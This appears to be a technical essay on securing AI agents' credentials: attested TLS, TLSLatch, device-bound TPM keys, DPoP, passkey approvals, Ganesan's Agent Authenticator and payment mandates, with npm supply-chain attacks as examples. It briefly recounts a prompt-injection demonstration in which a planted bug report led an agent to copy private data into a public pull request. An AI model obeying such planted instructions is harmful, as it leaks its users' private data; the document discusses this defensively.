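Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends attesting machines before they set up a private connection instead. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. In Anjuna's approach, each machine receives a shared secret only after passing attestation, and the machines use that secret to set up the connection. A machine that hasn't passed has no secret to authenticate with. But this approach also depends on the secret staying inside the attested machines. A copied secret would work for as long as the machines keep using it, whereas Cocos AI's criticised design replaced its key for every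 connection.

### Session attestation for unmodified services

Replacing the TLS code in an existing service can be a lot of work. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TLSLatch, which adds attestation from outside without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates.

A small observer program in the confidential VM watches for the key share that the server sends, and confirms that it came from an active connection on that VM. The observer then requests a report containing

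b = H(server's role, type of key exchange, server's key share)

The client's computer hashes the key share it received in the same way. A gate on that computer lets the opening message through but holds all later outgoing traffic until the report passes. In the toy example, the report commits to the genuine share, 10, but the client received 21 from the attacker, so the gate stays closed. If the attacker forwards the 10 unchanged, the client accepts it, but the attacker can't decrypt the connection without the secret, 3.

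The key share is public, but Sardar and colleagues insist that evidence needs a shared secret to prevent relays. Gu and colleagues instead rely on the observer to endorse only shares that the protected VM generated itself. Their written security proof therefore assumes that the VM's kernel, TLS library and observer all behave correctly and that the secret behind the share never leaves the VM. The two positions may be compatible, but TLSLatch would benefit from the same kind of automated analysis.

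Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on Hygon CSV, a Chinese confidential-VM technology, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. With TLSLatch, 1 KB requests took 57% to 66% less time than with the open-source gateway TNG in a mode that wraps one TLS connection inside another. Requests of 64 MB took 44% to 82% less time than with an Alibaba system that encrypts the data a second time.

TLSLatch can also attest the client's key share, which npm would need. Its guarantee requires a full handshake for every connection, so the operator has to turn off TLS's shortcuts for resuming earlier connections. A faster batch mode confirms many connections together, but the client may have sent its data by then, which would be acceptable for an audit but too late for an upload credential.

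### Finding out whose machine it is

Tying evidence to the connection doesn't help if the attacker owns the attested machine. The attacker can buy a server with a genuine chip, run the approved software on it, and let it produce a correct report about its own connection. If the attacker can then expose the machine's memory through a physical attack, they can read everything the client sends. To rule this out, the relying party needs to know who has physical control of the machine.

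*Proof of Cloud* combines the confidential VM's report with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. On Intel TDX, the VM's measurement registers and those of its virtual TPM record much of the same start-up process, so a verifier can check that the two sets agree. The virtual TPM depends on the measured state of the physical host. If an attacker combines a report from a machine at home with a TPM quote from a real data centre, the two sets should not match.

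The design relies on the provider not attacking its own hardware, on the grounds that the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. If the link to the TPM fails, the verifier still has the ordinary TDX evidence. The researchers built their prototype on Google Cloud. The method doesn't currently work with AMD SEV-SNP because AMD's reports lack comparable registers for software loaded after launch.

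TEE Anchor identifies machines without the TPM, using the unique identifier that every chip in the major TEE families has. This identifier appears in the chip's attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation signs a certificate for each chip it manages. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip identifier matches one of the organisation's certificates. When the organisation sells a machine, it can revoke the certificate for that machine's chip without waiting for the chip maker.

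In Sakurai's tests, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. By Sakurai's account, *Proof of Cloud* needed about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM quote and 550 for a physical one. Sakurai also counts the TPM as one more component to attack. Intel has a similar scheme that lets owners endorse their machines, but only for its own processors. A separate project, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members inspect machines in person and vote on new entries, which is slower but prevents any single company from deciding what is added.

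Checking a chip identifier against a list does not by itself stop the relay described at the start of this section, because the dishonest operator's approved server may be on the list and its genuine report would pass. Sakurai's claim to prevent relays assumes that the report data already includes something like the server's public key. The relying party therefore needs both a link between the report and the connection and a reason to trust the machine's location.

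| Remedy | What it adds | Whom to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-handshake attestation | Evidence tied to this connection's secrets | The software in the VM that handles the keys | The attacker has physical access to an approved machine |
| TLSLatch | Evidence that the VM generated this connection's key share | The VM's kernel, TLS library and observer, and the gate on the other side | The same |
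| *Proof of Cloud* | A link to a TPM certified by the cloud provider | The provider's physical security and certificates | An insider at the provider tampers with the hardware |
| TEE Anchor | A signed list of the organisation's chips | The organisation's physical security and record-keeping | Someone relays a listed machine's report, if nothing ties it to the connection |

### Questions for a supplier

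A supplier's claim to use attested TLS leaves most of this open. A relying party should ask for specific answers, and preferably test them:

- **Which value from this connection is in the signed report?** A nonce alone is not enough. The supplier should also show that its verifier rejects a report in which the value is wrong, empty or missing.
- **When does the check finish?** The other side should receive no credential or confidential data before then. The answer should cover resumed connections and how often a long connection repeats the check.
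- **Who could obtain the key that authenticates the connection?** Van Lare suggests asking whether a machine that never passed attestation could get it. It is also worth asking where the key is generated and how long it stays in use.
- **Would any genuine chip pass?** If so, an attacker's own server may qualify. If the supplier keeps a list of approved chips, the relying party should ask who signs it and how quickly a sold or compromised machine comes off it.
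- **Who has analysed the protocol, and which version?** A formal proof should cover the direction in use, which for npm means attesting the client, and the supplier should be able to show that the released code follows the design in the proof.

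## Giving an agent a key that cannot be copied

Even if attestation shows npm that a server is genuine and runs the approved agent, the agent still needs a credential to upload version 2.4.1. For most agents, that credential is a bearer secret, so anyone who copies it can use it from a machine that would fail attestation.

### What agents use now

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to the service, and it often holds the credential. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 open-source repositories and used a language model to classify their documentation. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, which usually stay valid for a long time. Only 8.5% used OAuth,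 a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access through short-lived tokens.

These figures are rough because about 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, and the language model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown". Even if every unknown server used OAuth, static secrets would still be the majority. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells tools for managing such credentials.

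One reason for the pattern is missing OAuth support. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but many services that people want to connect don't support it, so their tools ask for a long-lived API key. The key often ends up in an insecure configuration file.

Some of those files become public. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Owners are also slow to revoke leaked secrets. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

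### Stolen credentials and misused ones

The 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs, closely resembles the package example. Attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows and stole its npm publishing token. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, the token let them bypass the release process and publish malicious versions directly. These versions stayed on npm for four hours. They lacked the signed provenance records that Nx's build system normally attaches, which is how the maintainers knew they hadn't come from that system. But npm doesn't block packages without provenance, so people installed them.

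The malicious versions searched each victim's computer for more credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of them, and about half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian checked. Two days after the release, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. The malware also tried to use AI tools in its search on 366 systems, and on 95 of those the tool wrote the file it requested.

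A worm called Shai-Hulud automated this kind of theft a few weeks later. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reports in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) that the worm compromised over 500 packages. It collected GitHub tokens and cloud API keys, logged in to npm as the victim, and published infected versions of other packages. GitGuardian later analysed data from a second wave and found 33,185 distinct secrets from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were automated build machines.

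Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes another wave that hit more than 400 packages in August 2026. This version spread only when it found an npm token that could publish without two-factor authentication, a kind npm is phasing out for direct publishing.

In all these cases, the stolen tokens worked because the services checked only the token and not the machine that sent it.

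Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that involved no stolen credential, though it is often listed alongside these thefts. Using their own test repositories, the researchers planted instructions in a public bug report and asked an agent to look through the open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and copied personal details, including a salary, into a public pull request. It used its own legitimate access, which covered both kinds of repository, so locking its credential in hardware would not have prevented the attack.

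### Creating the key and proving where it is

With a device-bound key, the agent proves its identity by signing something new each time, so it never sends the secret itself. On a server with a TPM, the setup goes as follows:

1. The TPM generates a key pair and gives out the public key. The private key never leaves the chip in a form that anything else can read.
2. npm sends a nonce, and the TPM's attestation key signs a statement that contains the nonce and describes the new key. The statement commits to the public key and to certain attributes, including that the TPM generated the private key itself and that nobody can transfer it to another TPM.
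3. npm confirms that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. Every TPM has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer can certify. npm encrypts a challenge so that only the chip with that endorsement key can read it, and the chip releases the answer only if it also holds the attestation key.
4. npm stores the agent's public key under the maintainer's account.

The second and third steps are called key attestation. They are necessary because a public key from a TPM looks the same as one whose private key is stored in a text file. Apple and Android devices have their own versions of the procedure.

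On a rented server, the cloud provider can in principle copy the contents of a virtual TPM, including its keys, if the TPM has no hardware protection from the provider. A confidential VM can instead generate a key pair in its protected memory and put a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The provider can't read the private key, but software inside the VM might, because the memory is protected only from outside the VM. Protecting the key from both requires a separate protected component, such as the virtual TPM that Omega's design places at a higher privilege level than the agent.

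If an attacker can register their own key as the agent's, npm will accept whatever that key signs, and the key's attestation may be flawless. Until recently, someone with a leaked npm token that bypassed two-factor checks could create new tokens or add a maintainer. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), those actions, as well as changes to trusted publishing, now require a person to pass a two-factor challenge. Registering an agent's key would need at least the same protection.

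### Tokens that work only with the key

Many services use a key or password only at login and then issue an access token for later requests. If that is an ordinary token, a thief can ignore the key and take the token. An extension to OAuth called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) prevents this by putting a hash of the client's public key in the token. The client then sends a small signed proof with every request:

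| What the proof contains | What the service checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The public key | Its hash matches the one in the token | Using a stolen token with a different key |
| The request's method and web address | They match the actual request | Reusing a proof for another action or at another service |
| A hash of the access token | It matches the token sent | Combining a proof with another token |
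| The time and a unique identifier | The proof is recent and hasn't appeared before | Sending the same request twice |
| A nonce from the service, if it requires one | It matches a recent nonce | Preparing proofs for later use |

The nonce is optional, but without it, an intruder with brief access to the key could sign a batch of proofs with future dates, then use them elsewhere. The intruder would also need the matching token, but someone who can use the key can probably copy the token too.

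DPoP doesn't require the key to be in hardware. If the client keeps it in a file beside the token, a thief can take both, so npm would also need key attestation. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. For version 2.4.1, it would show that the key was used to authorize an upload to a certain address, but not which archive the agent meant to send. Malware that altered the request before encryption could substitute another file, so the agent should also sign a hash of the archive.

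Some agents work through a web browser, where the usual bearer secret is the cookie that keeps a user logged in. Device Bound Session Credentials, a web standard under development, has the browser create a key at login, in a TPM where possible. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must sign a challenge with the key to renew them. This protects less than DPoP, because a stolen cookie works until it expires, while a stolen DPoP token doesn't work without the key. But the browser signs far less often, which is practical for web pages that send hundreds of requests.

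### Cloud workload identity

Cloud systems can also avoid stored secrets by using workload identity, where the platform confirms a running program's identity and gives it a short-lived credential. In SPIRE, the main software for the SPIFFE framework, a local service checks properties of the requesting process before issuing the credential. Otsuka and colleagues consider WIMSE/SPIFFE the most mature of the authentication options they reviewed.

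A SPIFFE credential can be a signed token or a certificate whose private key the program uses to sign. The token is still a bearer secret, though a thief has less time to use it.

npm's trusted publishing works in a similar way, with GitHub issuing a short-lived token for the build workflow. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can now have several configurations and that a token needs to match only one of them. The most permissive configuration therefore determines how well the package is protected. GitHub recommends letting them only submit releases for review.

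TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, used trusted publishing when attackers targeted it in May 2026. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. They got code running on the build machine and took the short-lived token from its memory, so npm received the malicious versions under the project's legitimate identity. The attackers didn't need a long-lived token or a change to the publishing workflow.

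Nx also switched to trusted publishing after it was attacked, but it added a manual two-factor approval for every release. The TanStack case suggests that the approval was at least as important as the switch. If the TanStack build machine had used a hardware key, the attackers could not have copied it, but their code was already on that machine and might have been able to request signatures.

### The IETF drafts for agents

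Ganesan compares several proposals that would give agents better credentials. All are unfinished Internet-Drafts:

| Draft | Main idea | Connection to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG | A company's login service decides which applications an agent may reach on a user's behalf | None; it relies on the user's login session |
| AIMS | Treat agents as workloads, combining workload identity with OAuth and shared security alerts | Doesn't tie the agent's key to a device |
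| AAuth | Each agent has its own key and signs every request | Platform attestation is optional |
| PTV | Tie an agent's identity to evidence about its model and policy | The evidence comes from a TPM |
| Condition-bounded credentials | Let a key work only while a verified user is present at the device | The key is in a TPM |

AIMS appears to have the most institutional support. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By November, Ganesan cited it as a document of WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity. It would help a company manage its own agents, but npm couldn't use it to check whether a particular agent's key was in hardware.

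AAuth comes closer to what npm needs because the agent signs every request with its own key, but npm would have to require attestation, which AAuth makes optional. Condition-bounded credentials suit an agent on the maintainer's laptop better than one running overnight on a cloud server.

PTV is the only one in the table that would connect the key to the model, but it still depends on a trustworthy program to measure the model.

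### Using a key without copying it

Hardware can stop someone from copying a key, but it doesn't stop a program on the same machine from using it. A TPM signs for any software that presents the right authorisation. If the operating system gives the agent's user account access to the key, a compiler, a test or a dependency's install script running under that account may have access too.

The difference between copying and using determines how much a device-bound key would help in the package example:

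| What happens | With an API token | With a device-bound key |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the credential in a leaked file | They can publish from anywhere | The file doesn't contain a usable key |
| Malware runs briefly on the server | The thief can publish until someone revokes the token | The malware may get uploads signed while it runs |
| A malicious bug report persuades the agent to publish | The agent publishes with its token | The agent publishes with its key |
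| The operator replaces the model | The token still works | The key still works, unless something ties it to the model |
| An intruder gains administrator rights | They can copy the token or use it | They can use the key but not copy it |

The first two rows are a real improvement. An attacker who can't copy the key has to stay on the server to use it, where defenders have a chance to notice. Removing the malware or shutting down the server ends the attack, as long as npm requires fresh nonces.

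Device-bound keys help less against a worm. Ganesan expects a design with hardware keys and human approval to block the Shai-Hulud worm, partly because credentials wouldn't work on other machines. But Elastic Security Labs describes the worm finding a token and republishing packages in the same run, which suggests that it publishes from the infected machine. A device-bound key would be available there too, so most of the protection would have to come from human approval and from restricting who can use the key.

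The problem in the fourth row has a partial remedy. A TPM can attach a policy to a key so that the key works only when certain registers hold expected values. *PRA-TLS* restricts its attestation key in this way, so the key stops working if the machine boots altered software. An operator could do the same with the agent's signing key, but would have to update the policy after every kernel update.

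To tie the key to the model as well, a measured program would have to hash the weights and extend one of the registers in the policy with the result. Loading a different model would then lock the key until the next restart. This wouldn't work for a model behind an outside API.

### Finding out which program asked

One way to restrict the key is to have a separate signing program control it and check which process sent each request. Ganesan proposes a process-lineage check, in which the signer launches the agent and accepts requests only from processes it launched. Where the operating system allows it, the signer also checks the caller's code signature. Malware that the user starts separately fails the lineage check, so the signer rejects its requests.

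Lineage works less well inside a coding agent's own session, because everything the agent starts is its descendant, including any malicious install script in a dependency it installs. The signer would have to distinguish the program that legitimately requests signatures from the agent's other descendants.

Ganesan acknowledges that an intruder with administrator rights defeats the check. The operating system keeps the record of which process started which, and the signer is ordinary software. The intruder can therefore falsify the record, change the signer or take over a process that the signer already accepts. In each case, the TPM receives a properly authorised request.

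Intel SGX attestation covers an enclave but not the program that calls it, so a malicious program can call a genuine enclave and send it false inputs. *PRA-TLS* addresses this weakness by gathering stronger evidence about the calling program. For npm, the enclave could hold the agent's signing key, and the evidence would describe the program requesting signatures.

In *PRA-TLS*, a separate background program called the Attester Daemon measures the calling program. When the verifier sends a nonce, the daemon gets a TPM quote over the boot registers and hashes the calling program's code together with the nonce. A second enclave, used by the daemon, encrypts the nonce with a key that the first enclave can derive only if both are on the same machine. This prevents a malicious caller from forwarding the request to a clean server. The verifier then checks the quote and compares the program's hash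 with its reference value.

The daemon is harder to impersonate than Ganesan's signer because the boot registers include measurements of the daemon and the security policy that gives it sole access to the TPM's attestation functions. If an intruder replaces either one before a restart, the registers won't match their expected values. However, *PRA-TLS* assumes that nobody can modify the kernel, the daemon or the policy after start-up, and it excludes attacks that exploit bugs in them. An intruder who takes over the kernel of a running server can therefore defeat this check too.

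One part of the design deserves a closer look. As *PRA-TLS* describes the protocol, the TPM signs the registers and the nonce, while the program's hash travels separately as

H(hash of the program ‖ nonce)

The calling program passes these messages along, so it knows the nonce, and the approved program's hash may not be secret. If it isn't, a malicious caller could apparently calculate the expected value and send that instead. An automated proof with the Tamarin prover found no successful tampering, so the formal model may assume that the hash is also signed. Including the hash in the quote's signed field, as in output binding, would rule out this substitution.

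A program's hash is also less informative for an agent than for a compiled application. Many agents are Python or JavaScript programs, so a hash of the running executable might identify only the language's interpreter. The daemon would have to measure the agent's scripts and settings too.

The extra evidence in *PRA-TLS* raised the median connection time from 2.758 to 1,301 milliseconds. About 170 milliseconds of the increase came from creating a new key pair, which the ordinary connection didn't have to do. A delay of just over a second hardly matters for a package release, but it would matter for an agent that opens hundreds of connections.

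### Signing version 2.4.1

Separating the programs may be more practical than recognising them. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines (VMs), each with its own attestation, as a way to isolate agents. For a package release, the operator could run dependencies and tests in one VM, the agent in a second and the signing program in a third. The test VM would have no connection to the signer, so a malicious install script could damage the build but couldn't request a signature. An intruder who controlled the host could still interfere, unless the machines were confidential VMs.

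The signer should also refuse to sign arbitrary data. It could accept only a package name, a version number and the hash of an archive, then sign those together with npm's nonce. Shai-Hulud spread by infecting the other packages of maintainers it had compromised. If the maintainer had registered the key for only one package, an attacker couldn't use a stolen session to infect her others.

An agent that has followed instructions in a malicious bug report can still send the signer a valid request for the right package. npm could limit the damage by letting the agent's key submit releases to the review queue for the maintainer's approval, but not publish them. An attacker who got a signature could then only add a file to that queue.

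## Recording human approval with passkeys

If the agent's key can only add releases to a review queue, the maintainer's approval decides whether version 2.4.1 reaches the public, so npm needs evidence that she gave it. A passkey is an obvious way to collect that evidence because many developers already have one. But passkeys were designed for logging in, and an approval has to show more than a login does.

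### A passkey login, step by step

Websites use passkeys through a standard called WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), as a formal recommendation in August. In WebAuthn, the authenticator is the device or program that holds the private key, in this case the maintainer's phone.

Once she has registered a passkey with npm, each login runs as follows:

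1. npm's server generates a random challenge, which does the same job as a nonce in attestation. npm's web page passes it to the browser and asks for a signature.
2. The browser checks the site identifier, which is the domain name the passkey belongs to. A page can use only its own domain or a parent of it. A page at login.example.com can ask for passkeys belonging to example.com, but not for those of m.login.example.com.
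3. The browser writes a short record, the client data, containing the challenge and the page's origin (its protocol, domain and port). The browser fills in the origin itself, so a web page can't claim to be another site.
4. The phone receives the site identifier and a hash of the client data. It finds a passkey for exactly that site and asks the maintainer for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
5. The phone assembles the authenticator data, which is usually 37 bytes long: a hash of the site identifier, one byte of flags and a counter. It then signs

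   authenticator data ‖ H(client data)

6. npm looks up the stored public key, verifies the signature, and compares the challenge, origin, site identifier and flags with the values it expects.

Steps 2 and 3 protect people from phishing. If the maintainer follows a link to a convincing copy of npm's login page, her browser won't offer the npm passkey there, even if she doesn't notice the wrong address. This depends on an uncompromised browser, because malware that controls the browser can put any origin in the client data.

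### What the flags and the counter show

The user-presence flag means somebody performed a simple gesture, usually a touch. The user-verification flag means the authenticator also checked a PIN or a biometric. npm should require the second flag, because under WebAuthn's default setting a login can succeed without it.

Even the verification flag doesn't identify a person. Several people may know the PIN or have a fingerprint enrolled on the same phone, and W3C treats them all as one user. Two logins verified as the same user may therefore have been performed by different people.

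Two more flags show whether the passkey may be copied to other devices and whether a backup exists now. The flags byte is the sum of the flags that are set: 1 for presence, 4 for verification, 8 for copying allowed, and 16 for an existing backup. A touch on a device-bound security key therefore gives 1, a fingerprint on a device-bound passkey gives 5, and a fingerprint on a synced, backed-up passkey gives 29.

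The counter should rise with every signature. If npm last recorded 41 and the next login arrives with 41 or less, someone may be using a copy of the key. But the authenticator may also have malfunctioned, or npm may have processed two logins out of order. Even if the key was copied, the mismatch doesn't show whether the latest signature came from the original or the copy. Some authenticators don't keep a counter and always send zero.

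### Make, model and synced copies

When an authenticator creates a passkey, it can sign the new public key with a separate attestation key, whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The signed data include a number that identifies the type of authenticator, usually its make and model. Identical units share this number, so npm can look up how well that model protects its keys but can't tell one unit from another. An employer can arrange for attestation that identifies individual devices.

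Without a valid attestation signature, the model number is an unverified claim. The standard also allows self attestation, in which the new passkey's own key signs the statement, but this gives npm no evidence about the hardware.

Attestation hardly matters for most websites, and many don't ask for it, but it matters when one of the parties is an agent. The W3C standard allows an authenticator to be ordinary software, even on a server, so a program could create a passkey, set the presence and verification flags itself, and produce valid signatures without anyone present. To treat the flags as evidence of a human gesture, npm needs attestation from an authenticator model that it trusts to require one.

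A synced passkey can reach other devices through a cloud account, a direct transfer or an exported file. The attestation from registration therefore describes the device that created the passkey, which may not be the device that later signs with it.

If npm wants approval to prove possession of one particular device, it should accept only device-bound passkeys. Each passkey has a flag, fixed when the authenticator creates it, that shows whether the passkey can be copied. With device-bound passkeys, the maintainer would need a second registered device in case she loses the first.

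### Why the approval does not identify the agent

Suppose npm asks the maintainer to approve version 2.4.1 with her passkey. The signed data include the challenge, the origin, the site identifier, the flags and the counter. None of these fields identifies the agent that prepared the release, the model it used or the machine it ran on. If an attacker's modified agent had put a different file in the queue, her signature would not reveal the change.

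The authenticator has even less information than npm does. It receives only a hash of the client data, so it can't display the challenge, even if the challenge represents something meaningful. Its prompt can show which site is requesting a signature and for which account. The description of the release appears elsewhere, typically on a web page.

npm can at least tie the signature to the file. Instead of using a purely random challenge, it can hash the package name, the version, the archive's hash and a random value together, and use the result as the challenge. The maintainer's signature then commits to one archive, and nobody can reuse it for another. This is output binding again, with a phone in place of a server. It doesn't guarantee that the page she was reading described that archive.

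It also doesn't show that she understood the description. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt. W3C treats the gesture as a common way to indicate consent, but npm receives evidence only of the gesture.

Some companies want to fill the gap with a record designed for approvals. *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a proposal to bind a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. npm would then know which action the record covers, but would have to rely on the provider's assertion that a person was present.

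### The Agent Authenticator

An agent can't use an ordinary passkey on its own account, because every use needs a human gesture. The signing program that Ganesan proposes, the Agent Authenticator, would give agents their own site-specific keys and use the person's passkey only to set limits and approve important actions. The design has four keys:

| Key | Where it is | How long it lasts | What it is for |
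|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's own passkey device | Long-lived, and preferably device-bound | Signing mandates and approving single actions |
| Identity key | The Agent Authenticator's secure hardware | As long as the device or cloud environment | Identifying the Agent Authenticator |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, with one key for each agent and service | On a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, for one task | Signing requests to that service |
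| Evidence key | The same hardware, separate from the credential keys | Replaced at intervals | Signing the log of actions |

The browser supplies the origin when a person uses a passkey, but Ganesan has the runtime supply it for an agent. The runtime is the program that launches the agent and controls its network connections, and it reads the origin from the live TLS connection. The model can request an action, but it can't choose which site the signature is for. If a malicious bug report sends the agent to a fake registry, the agent has no key for that address, and a signature captured there wouldn't work at npm. The check doesn't stop an instruction to misuse npm itself, because the origin is correct.

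#### Assurance levels

A service that accepts agents from many kinds of machine would have to understand many attestation formats. The Agent Authenticator converts them into one of four levels, which a verifier then appraises:

| Level | Protection of the agent's keys | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key in a file |
| AL1 | A system key store without hardware isolation, or cloud workload identity alone | A cloud platform's short-lived credential |
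| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, while the rest of the machine is not isolated | A TPM, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measured runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro Enclaves, Arm CCA |

npm could then write a short rule, such as requiring AL2 and human approval to publish. The levels also reveal less about the individual machine than raw attestation does, which makes it somewhat harder for services to track an agent from site to site.

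A single number is simple, but it omits most of what npm's verifier learned from the full report. AL3 requires a measured runtime, but npm can't determine from it which model's weights the server loaded or who has physical access to the building. I would use the level to reject weak machines and still ask for the detailed evidence before an important release.

#### Signed mandates

A mandate in this design specifies the agent's key, the Agent Authenticator and its minimum level, and the permitted services and actions. It also specifies which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. For the package, a mandate might let one key submit releases of one library to npm's queue for seven days but require the maintainer's approval to publish them.

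The Agent Authenticator shows her the mandate in plain language, and she signs it with her passkey. The challenge is the mandate's hash, so existing phones and security keys need no modification. npm checks her signature and the key's attestation, then stores the agent's public key as a separate credential on her account. She can revoke that credential without affecting her own login.

Ganesan describes the approver's key as an ordinary passkey but doesn't say which site it is for. Browsers restrict each passkey to one site, so the choice matters. If the maintainer signs with her npm passkey, the request has to come from a page on npm's domain. If she signs with a passkey for another site, npm needs a reliable way to learn that it is hers.

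#### Approving a single action

For each request, the Agent Authenticator signs a structure called AgentData. It contains the site identifier and origin, npm's challenge, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the action. Two new flags replace the passkey flags for user presence and user verification. The first means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the second means that a person approved this action.

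When the action needs approval, the Agent Authenticator sends a summary to the maintainer's phone. Her passkey signs the hash of the AgentData, and the request includes both her signature and the agent's. Since the AgentData include npm's challenge, the approval covers one action and expires with it. The procedure is the same whether the agent runs on her laptop or on a remote server.

npm verifies all of this before it issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. It should also confirm that the mandate's permissions really cover the action, because the mandate flag comes from the Agent Authenticator and is no better than the software that set it.

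Ganesan treats any counter that fails to increase as a sign of copying and revokes the credential. This rule looks too strict to me, because agents often open many connections at once. If request 58 reaches npm before request 57, an agent whose key was never copied loses its credential. W3C leaves the response to each site for this sort of reason.

#### Delegation that narrows

An agent may pass part of its job to another agent if its mandate allows this. The second agent's mandate can't add services or actions, expire later than the first agent's, or lower the minimum assurance level. Every agent in the chain needs its own attested key. An agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud also gets a new key and a narrower mandate, so the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

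Suppose the maintainer's agent may submit releases of two packages until Friday. It could let a second agent submit releases of one of them until Wednesday, and the second agent could not extend that deadline or add the other package. However, these rules don't limit the total number of releases. If the original mandate allowed only one release, two child mandates could each allow one and still satisfy the rules separately. npm would have to count releases under both child mandates against the original mandate's limit.

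Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation or measured anything, and the security argument is informal. Ganesan plans to model registration, approval and delegation in an automated prover. Until then, the predictions of how the design would have performed against past credential thefts are reasoned judgements. The threat model also excludes a person who knowingly approves something harmful, but people are more likely to approve something harmful without realising it.

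### What payment mandates contain

Payment companies have a similar problem because, when an agent buys something, the shop and the bank want proof of what the customer allowed. Version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), called the *Agentic Payment Protocol* in its specification, defines two mandates to provide that proof.

The shop first signs a description of the basket. The checkout mandate contains a hash of that description and shows the shop that the agent may buy those items. The payment mandate commits to the same hash and shows the card network, the payment processor and the payment credential's supplier that the agent may pay for them.

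If the customer is present, she approves the final basket and payment. Both mandates are then "closed", meaning they cover one exact transaction. If she is away, she approves "open" mandates in advance, which set limits on the purchase and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs closed mandates that must fit within those limits. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary deterministic code, never a language model, to check that they do.

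Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which the company developed with Google, is a format for the evidence itself. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The Mastercard draft chains together up to three signed layers:

| Layer | Contents | Signed by | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
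| 1 | The customer's identity details, the card's last four digits and the public key of her device | The credential provider | About a year |
| 2, customer present | The final basket and payment | The customer's device | About 15 minutes |
| 2, customer away | Limits on the purchase, and the agent's public key | The customer's device | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, customer away | The final payment, for the card network, and the final basket, for the shop | The agent | About 5 minutes |

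In one of the draft's examples, a customer asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can enforce the price and the shop. Brand, colour and size are included only for information, so a $290 racket in the wrong size could pass the automatic checks.

### Where payment mandates depend on trust

In AP2, the verifier may accept a "user-signed" mandate signed either with the user's own credential or by an agent provider on a trusted list. The provider's signature proves that the provider vouches for the user's agreement. A shop in a dispute would want to know which kind of signature it has.

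AP2 also includes a rule meant to stop an agent from using the same permission twice. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. But the *Agentic Payment Protocol* treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker will ignore this rule. The payment companies therefore have to enforce the limit by keeping their own record of which mandates an agent has used.

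The customer consents on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by deterministic code. This prevents a hijacked model from redrawing the approval screen, but the agent still assembles the mandate shown there. The protocol lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the company behind the agent may also run the trusted surface.

The mandates and receipts can prove what the user's key signed, but what she saw depends on the trusted surface. The specification therefore slightly overstates what they prove about the user when it says they can later serve as evidence of what she and each of the other parties saw.

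npm could borrow one idea directly. In AP2 the shop describes the basket, and everyone else refers to the hash of that description. npm could likewise sign a description of the file in its queue and ask the maintainer to approve its hash. The agent would then have no opportunity to describe the release differently to each of them.

### How far the standards have got

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for a common specification.

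FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists work in development, including technical extensions, delegation methods and best practices, but no finished specification. In September, Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the main tasks were still ahead, including creating phishing-resistant ways to authorise an agent and a way for shops to verify that authorisation.

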